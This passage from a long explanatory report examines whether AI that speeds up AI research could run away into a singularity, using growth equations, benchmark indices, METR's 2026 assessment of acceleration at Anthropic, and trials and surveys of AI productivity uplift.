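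There are two reasons to be careful with these ratios. First, the 26.7 hours was converted from scores on another scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than measured by METR. A similar conversion by Todd predicted an 80 per cent horizon of about 6 hours for Mythos, and METR then measured 3.1. Halving the extrapolated figure would still leave it at more than 60 times OpenAI's. Second, real work includes tasks that are impossible or badly specified. If a fifth of tasks are like this, no AI system can reliably exceed 80 per cent at any length, and its 80 per cent horizon will be tiny however able it is. Naam discusses this objection, but it could still account for much of the gap. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will replace researchers should rely more on company data like these, with the impossible tasks removed, than on the longest test a model can pass.

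### One scale from many benchmarks

Time horizons come from one family of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, because single benchmarks become useless too quickly. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve, which can be written as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

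C is the model's general ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Under this formula, a gain in ability that lifts a score from 50 to 73 per cent would lift a score of 95 per cent only to 98. Saturation is a problem because such a small change is easy to mistake for noise.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common, but models released between them have scores on both older and newer benchmarks. Those scores link the two, just as shared opponents let people rank chess players who have never met. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

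The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, and companies can train their models to do well on popular ones. Averaging also hides differences that matter to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although their index scores are similar.

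Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the time horizon would have doubled every seven and a half months before April 2024 and every four months afterward. These doubling times agree well with METR's trends, which makes it more likely that the acceleration in 2024 was real. However, the two measures are not fully independent, since both include coding tasks and cover many of the same models.

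The size of a measured acceleration depends on where the forecaster places the break. A line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025 rises by about 18 points a year, a fifth faster than the longer trend, because of the choice of those two endpoints. Shorter periods exaggerate errors in the scores. Suppose progress is steady at 15 points a year, and the newest model happens to score 3 points too high. The slope is then 16.5 points a year over the last two years but 33 over the last two months, so the rate of progress seems to have more than doubled.

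Outside estimates put Mythos close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's internal version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two months. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that later models on the internal version fit a single jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one. Todd thought the jump was most likely due to chance, or to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

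Forecasters need results from later models to tell a jump from a lasting change of slope. If the doubling time of the horizon falls from four months to two, the horizon after four months is twice as long as the old trend predicted. That difference is small next to the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Mythos, where the top of the interval was more than six times the bottom. The horizon is four times as long as predicted after eight months, and eight times after a year. With intervals this wide, forecasters could need most of a year to be confident that progress had sped up, and a sharp singularity, as defined here, lasts about a year.

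## Whether AI that improves AI would run away

Extending a trend is a poor way to forecast what will happen once AI does most AI research, because the cause of the trend will have changed. People on both sides of the dispute study this question with a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They mostly agree on the equation's form but disagree about which numbers to use in it.

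### The equation and its threshold

Let S be the efficiency of AI software. If a better training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, S has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. The equation gives the proportional growth rate of S:

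growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers get twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, quadrupling S halves the percentage rate at which the same team improves software.

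As long as people do the research, any β above zero slows growth unless companies keep hiring. If AI does all of it, R can grow without new staff. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and it increases only if λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, must exceed 1. The value of r is the number of times S doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

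The table works through three cases with β = 0.5, starting from a first doubling that takes a year.

| r | λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 71% as long | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | equally long | 10 years | never |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 19% longer | 24.6 years | never |

In the bottom row, AI does all the research and progress still slows down, so Good was wrong that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design machines. Progress in the middle row is still fast by ordinary standards. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a common estimate of the current rate, software becomes 243 times as efficient in five years without any acceleration. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on whether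 an explosion is near.

Even r = 2 does not guarantee a sharp singularity. Suppose AI needs ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, to go from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing everyone. If efficiency is tripling every year at the start, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and at r = 2 all ten take 25 months. For all ten to fit into a year, the first would have to take 3.6 months. A sharp singularity therefore needs both a high r and a large jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

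The equation also treats improvement as continuous, although a new model takes months to design and train. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. He proves that a blow-up requires generation times to shrink towards zero, fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. That seems highly unlikely, but growth can be explosive even if generation times don't shrink. If each generation adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. At three months a generation, this takes 15 months. Under the continuous version of the rule, the system would reach infinity after three months.

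Ord also has a reservation about using S to measure software efficiency. More efficient software gives a company more AI workers of a given ability, so the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter. But efficiency has the advantage of a natural scale, which intelligence lacks. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is logarithmic.

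### What the data give for r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency (S) divided by the growth rate of research effort (R). Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about threefold. This gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly on the threshold.

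Other published growth rates would put r well to either side of it:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort triples yearly | r if effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

These estimates of efficiency are weak because nobody observes S directly. Researchers infer it from the progress that growth in computing power does not explain, and companies have published little about the computation behind their models since 2024. Research effort is just as hard to measure, because a headcount includes people who do no research and leaves out AI labour. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now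 growing much faster than threefold and efficiency has not sped up to match, r is lower than the older data suggest.

Tom Davidson, who added self-improvement to Cotra's forecast in 2023, later worked with Daniel Eth to compare software progress in several areas of computer science with growth in the number of researchers in each. They concluded that r was probably above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. But counting only researchers probably overstates r, because the computing power for their experiments was also growing.

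All these figures come from research by people, and λ could be different for AI. Copies of one model may tend to try the same ideas. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from 2026, predicts more "loss and repetition" as companies add agents and computing power, and progress that looks more linear than exponential. With β = 0.5, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.6. But AI agents can immediately share everything they learn, which could raise λ above the human value. Nobody has published an estimate of λ for a workforce of AI agents.

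### Whether scarce computing power breaks the loop

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, the effect of extra AI researchers depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting.

Research effort, R, depends on research labour, L, and computing power for experiments, E, which both start at 1. If R = 2/(1/L + 1/E), neither input can easily replace the other. With E fixed, even unlimited labour can only double research effort, so the loop soon stops. If R = (L + E)/2, labour can fully replace computing power, and effort has no ceiling. In the intermediate case, R = L^a × E^(1−a), where a is labour's share of research spending. Effort then rises only with S^a, so the loop runs away only if r exceeds 1/a, rather than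 1. One estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a is 1/3, r would have to exceed 3.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to find out which case is realistic, using data from leading AI companies. In one version of their model, labour and computing power could easily replace each other. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the largest AI models, they hardly could.

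The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If small models are good enough for testing an idea, every gain in efficiency also lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. If an idea has to work at full size before anyone can trust it, each experiment still needs a lot of compute. The difference between 1.5-fold yearly gains in small models and 2.5-fold gains in the largest suggests that many improvements help mainly at scale, so small tests could miss them. It also suggests that better algorithms would stop helping if training runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give another possible explanation for the difference, that researchers looked for methods that suit huge models because companies were about to build them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have found different methods.

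Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop could not do so alone, but it is slower because factories and power stations take time to build. It therefore matters more for the 2030s than for a sharp singularity before 2030.

### The case for a runaway

Davidson, a leading proponent of the software explosion, focuses on software because it can improve without new factories. Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, a company can run huge numbers of copies on chips it already owns. Research effort then jumps, and if r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating from that higher speed until software nears its limits. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but only about a 20 per cent chance that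 it would compress more than ten years into one, which is closer to a sharp singularity.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

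Patel changed his mind because of progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a good concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want a training method that works, even if nobody knows why, and deep learning has needed little new theory. AI that can patiently search through and combine known ideas would therefore be enormously valuable to them.

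His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified attention, its main ingredient, as a way to pass information across long texts. An AI system that tried every promising combination of existing ideas might have found it sooner.

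The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a new training method may need thousands of chips for weeks before anyone knows whether it works. Success in mathematics therefore shows that AI can supply research labour, but not whether that labour is useful without more computing power. Patel also describes AI as picking "low-hanging fruit". A large supply of easy improvements would produce a burst of progress, but β could rise once AI has used them up.

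Cunningham and colleagues show how a burst like this could end. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Many of the improvements that are easiest to check have similar limits. For example, if a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, perfect code can make it at most twice as fast.

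Patel's forecast about every field also requires progress in AI research to carry over to work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow, checkable tasks, with slower progress elsewhere for lack of suitable data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models cannot automate all office work and that their poor ability to learn on the job makes them less productive. He relies on automated research to fix this. Such research could discover a method for learning efficiently from experience, which would spread progress from narrow tasks to broad ones.

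### How strong the loop is now

Patel cites several signs that AI is already speeding up AI research, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has doubled in speed. He also reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use increased their spending on AI coding from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. The OpenAI figures measure spending, but a runaway depends on how much extra progress that spending produces.

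To estimate this for today's mixture of people and AI, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = r × (gain in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index) × (index points gained per unit of ln S)

The loop sustains acceleration on its own if the product of the three factors exceeds 1. They put r at 1 and the last factor at about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point, so to sustain the acceleration, 4.8 would have to make the company's whole research effort about 15 per cent more productive than 4.7 did.

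When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4/16 = 0.087), which makes the strength of the loop 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Labour is also only part of research effort. If its share is a third, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and the strength falls to 0.19.

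The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar result in September 2026, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He illustrated this with Cunningham and colleagues' model. If a strength of 1 is needed, his estimate implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. This is the strength of the whole loop, and r is only one of its three factors. If r is 1 and the last factor is 6.5, Naam's estimate implies that each index point adds about 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, or 28 to 64 per cent over the 16 points.

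A weak loop today is compatible with a runaway later. The threshold r > 1 applies when AI does all the research and effort rises in proportion to S. The other two factors then multiply to 1, so the strength of the loop equals r. People still do much of the work, so better software now raises total effort by much less. If r is 1.2, the loop's strength could rise from 0.2 now to 1.2 under full automation, if computing power does not limit it. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, and measurements of partly automated research cannot answer that.

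Averages over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the engineers' whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 17 per cent a point, just above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and the paper's lead author, Tom Cunningham, call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam gives another reason for doubt, arguing that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. If growth in spending and chip supply slows, AI could contribute a great deal to research without any visible acceleration.

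### Diminishing returns and other limits

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that supporters of the singularity carry a heavy burden of proof. *Against the singularity hypothesis* illustrates the growth they assume with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this model, machine intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such growth would have to continue through many orders of magnitude, and a few years of fast progress are poor evidence that it will.

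Thorstad's main empirical reason is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In chip design, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going by putting in far more labour and money.

This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but a runaway only requires β to be smaller than λ. The chip figures imply a high r. Capacity that doubles every two years doubles about 21 times in 43 years. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so companies had to increase research effort about 18-fold to keep up the pace, which is just over four doublings. Dividing 21 doublings of capacity by about four doublings of effort gives an r of about 5. Chips did not run away because people designed them, and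 the number of designers did not rise automatically with chip performance. AI software could have much lower returns than chips, but Thorstad's examples do not show that it does.

In 2016, the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gives six reasons why their intelligence might still not run away. Yampolskiy (2017) answers each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

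| Walsh | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|
| A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess | Nobody has given a dog thousands of years to learn |
| Human intelligence is not a special tipping point | It may be, because a person with unlimited time and memory could carry out any computation |
| Being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it | An AI better than people at everything would also be better at AI research |
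| Endless improvements can add up to a finite total | Shrinking improvements can also add up to infinity |
| Physical and other laws may limit intelligence | The limits may be too far off to matter |
| Some problems are unsolvable or take too long to compute | An AI can be superintelligent without solving them |

Yampolskiy considers the difference between doing a task and improving at it the strongest objection to runaway self-improvement, but later developments have weakened it. Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning had not improved itself and that people had made every advance in its algorithms. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Patel, Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Limits on intelligence and computation could stop an explosion at some level, but that level need not be near the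 human one.

Walsh and Yampolskiy are both right about the mathematics of diminishing returns. Walsh identifies a weakness in Good's argument, which is that gains that keep halving add up to a finite total. Yampolskiy's counterexample is the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. But it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, which at one improvement a month is over a thousand years, so growth without limit can still be too slow for a singularity. Yampolskiy's better reply is that a system that improves itself might also get better at finding improvements. The quantity r compares this effect with diminishing returns.

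### A model that pointed to about 2030

One simple model of AI improving AI gives a date for the singularity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, measures the level of AI, A, by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months while people are the engineers. He sets human intelligence at 100 times the level of AI in 2019, because a median estimate of the brain's speed was about 100 times that of the Summit supercomputer. At the assumed growth rate, AI catches up in ten years. AI then replaces the human engineers and growth follows dA/dt = kA², so A reaches infinity 2.2 years later. The total is about 12 years, which puts the singularity at roughly 2030.

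Kendiukhov calls this a lower bound on the date, partly because computing power alone does not make a machine intelligent. The date is also early because his second stage has no diminishing returns (λ = 1 and β = 0 in Jones's equation). With β = 0.5 and r = 2, the blow-up would come 4.3 years after AI takes over. With r = 1.2, it would come nearly 22 years after, moving the date from about 2030 to about 2050.

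Kendiukhov also added random shocks to the model. Without shocks, growth in his simulations blew up after about 25 periods. With moderate shocks, some runs blew up after roughly 26, 85 or 180 periods, and others had not blown up by the end of the 200 periods simulated. A setback lowers A, which also lowers the growth rate, so recovery is slow. The shocks also grow with A², so runs close to blowing up face the largest setbacks. Large enough shocks can therefore prevent a singularity within any reasonable time, even when the underlying growth is hyperbolic.

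That result depends on how the shocks grow, and nobody has measured this for AI. Such shocks could include a chip shortage, a failed training run or a government order to stop. Kendiukhov also found that large shocks can make hyperbolic growth look exponential, so a steady trend in capabilities would not prove that the loop is weak.

### The measurement that would decide it

Whitfill and Cunningham say the least certain link in their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress. To measure this in a way both sides could accept, a company would have to keep computing power for experiments fixed, increase AI research labour, and record how much its software efficiency, S, improves. If S more than doubles each time cumulative AI effort doubles, r is above 1 even with scarce chips, and Davidson's loop can run. If S less than doubles, software alone will not run away, however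 much of the research AI does. The company would have to repeat the test over several doublings of AI effort, since the first may only use up easy improvements, and check the results on large models as well as small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive with human teams but cheaper with AI agents. As an even cheaper substitute, companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers, which all of these calculations require.

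## What METR found inside Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The study is the closest thing yet to an experiment on whether AI research can enter a runaway feedback loop, because it examined how fast a leading company improved its models while AI took over more of the work. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was now the main reason.

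### Access and redactions

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and how much employees used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

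The records covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date each model from the day most employees could use it. Outsiders have to use launch dates, but a model may help build its successor before it launches, or may never launch. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data.

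METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying these details could help other developers move faster. METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

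The comparisons that METR could publish suggest that Anthropic had been understating how much AI sped up its research. Anthropic had a reason to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public, but its chief executive was also calling for a slowdown. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR told readers the public version understated the acceleration.

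### Twice the old pace

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. dprkay puts the newer rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as in two years at its earlier pace.

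The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of scale. That choice matters because a point on the index has no natural size. If the hardest benchmarks are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest, and less if the benchmarks are closer together. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Fithian raised a similar problem with using human time as the scale for time horizons.

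When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier figures understate its progress at the time, which would make the later speedup look too large. If its models had been gaining 20 points a year before October 2025 instead of 15, a later rate of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its models may be the better guide to real ability.

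A single jump in scores could also look like an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes that much harder to argue, because the scores of the later ones keep rising along the steeper line. It also raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Even dprkay's alternative, which has a jump at Mythos, needs a steeper slope too.

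METR's overall judgement was "around twice" the old rate, though the team said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Readers can't reproduce this judgement from the index because it also drew on the redacted evidence. The figure was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, whose 2025 forecasts drew on METR's time horizons, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

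All these numbers apply to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress may have been slower on work with vague goals, such as designing AI evaluations, which Kinniment and colleagues found models were still weak at.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up simply by increasing its training compute faster than before, but found other causes harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had not agreed on a figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted text, notes that Anthropic redacted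 the reasons for METR's guess.

If AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would make Anthropic 1.8 times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use 1.7 in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which brought forward their forecasts. The figures differ slightly because there is no single correct way to divide credit between causes that multiply each other. Suppose that hiring and AI each make progress 1.41 times as fast, so that together they double it. Removing either one would cut the speed from 2 times the original to 1.41, a loss of 59 per cent of the extra speed, so the two shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

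AI seems to help researchers test more ideas. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

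### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Suppose that half of a team's work is coding and AI makes coding 8 times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours for everything else and 6.25 for coding, or 56.25 in total. The team is working 1.8 times as fast, not 8 times. If coding took no time at all, the other 50 hours would remain, so the team could never work more than twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s,

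speed of the whole = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied a similar argument to computers with many processors.

The factor of 8 in this example comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code. The share of one half is only an assumption. The table shows how much the result depends on what else happens.

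| Assumption | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| Half the work is coding, which becomes 8 times faster | 1.8 |
| Coding becomes only 4 times faster | 1.6 |
| Coding becomes 8 times faster, but checking the code takes a quarter of the time that writing it used to | 1.5 |
| Half of all time is spent waiting for experiments, a quarter on coding and a quarter on other work | 1.3 |
| Coding becomes 8 times faster and all other work 1.5 times faster | 2.5 |

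A limit of 2 may be too high. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, but although they were useful, they did not save the company that much time. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

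The limit could also be too strict, because AI helps with more than coding. Anthropic tested this using 129 cases in which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 was judged better in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos in 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked cases where people had chosen badly, the test does not show that Claude has better research judgement in general, but it does suggest that AI will speed up the other half of the work too.

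Researchers can also change the way they work. The calculation assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, but when code is quick to write, a team can test ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. If coding can partly replace thinking, the limit disappears. Under the intermediate formula from the dispute over scarce computing power, with equal weights for coding and other work, 8 times as much coding multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. In a note whose title mentions the same factor of 8, METR concludes that the uplift of Anthropic's researchers (how many times faster they work with AI than without it) is plausibly more than 2.

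### From faster progress back to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) reasons in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She starts from METR's finding that progress has doubled and works out how much faster the researchers must have become:

1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Since compute has not grown faster than before, algorithms must account for all the extra speed. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
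2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the gain, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, researchers need a larger uplift just to keep up the new pace, so Cotra puts it at roughly 10 times.

She notes that this fits informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October.

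The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the second step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Under Cotra's equal weighting, a gain of 2 to 3 requires researchers to be 4 to 9 times as fast. That range would be 2.8 to 5.2 if labour had a weight of two thirds, and 8 to 27 if it had a weight of one third. A poll result of 12 would therefore fit many versions of the argument, including some in which the overall acceleration is well below 2.

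By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 10 would also require AI to speed up at least 90 per cent of a researcher's work, even if that work then took no time at all. If coding was half the job, faster coding alone could not produce that uplift. So if Cotra is right, either AI already helps with nearly everything that Anthropic's researchers do, or they have replaced much of their slow work with large numbers of cheap experiments. If neither is true, AI's contribution to the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

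### Trials and self-reports

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed it had saved them time. On average, they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

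METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers from the earlier trial, and 4 per cent less for the 47 new ones. Neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the real effect was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI had become unwilling to work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the rules. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it difficult to record the time spent on each task.

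METR turned to a survey, which has the opposite problem. In *2026 05 11 ai usage survey*, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed it. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

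The table puts these results on one scale, with 1 meaning that AI makes no difference.

| Source | What it measured | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Speed on real tasks | 0.8 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | Speed on real tasks | 1.2 |
| Follow-up, new developers | Speed on real tasks | 1.0 |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | Value of work, by self-report | 1.4 to 2 |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | Speed, by self-report | 3 |
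| Anthropic's research staff, March 2026 | Output, by self-report | 4 |
| Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | Speed, by self-report | 12 |

The figures rise over time, and better models must account for some of that. But the method also changes from timing work to asking for opinions, and the subjects change from outsiders to employees of an AI company with access to unreleased models. We can't separate these effects, because nobody has run a randomised trial inside a leading AI company. METR considers the Slack polls very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic also thought the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4.

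### What companies publish about automated research

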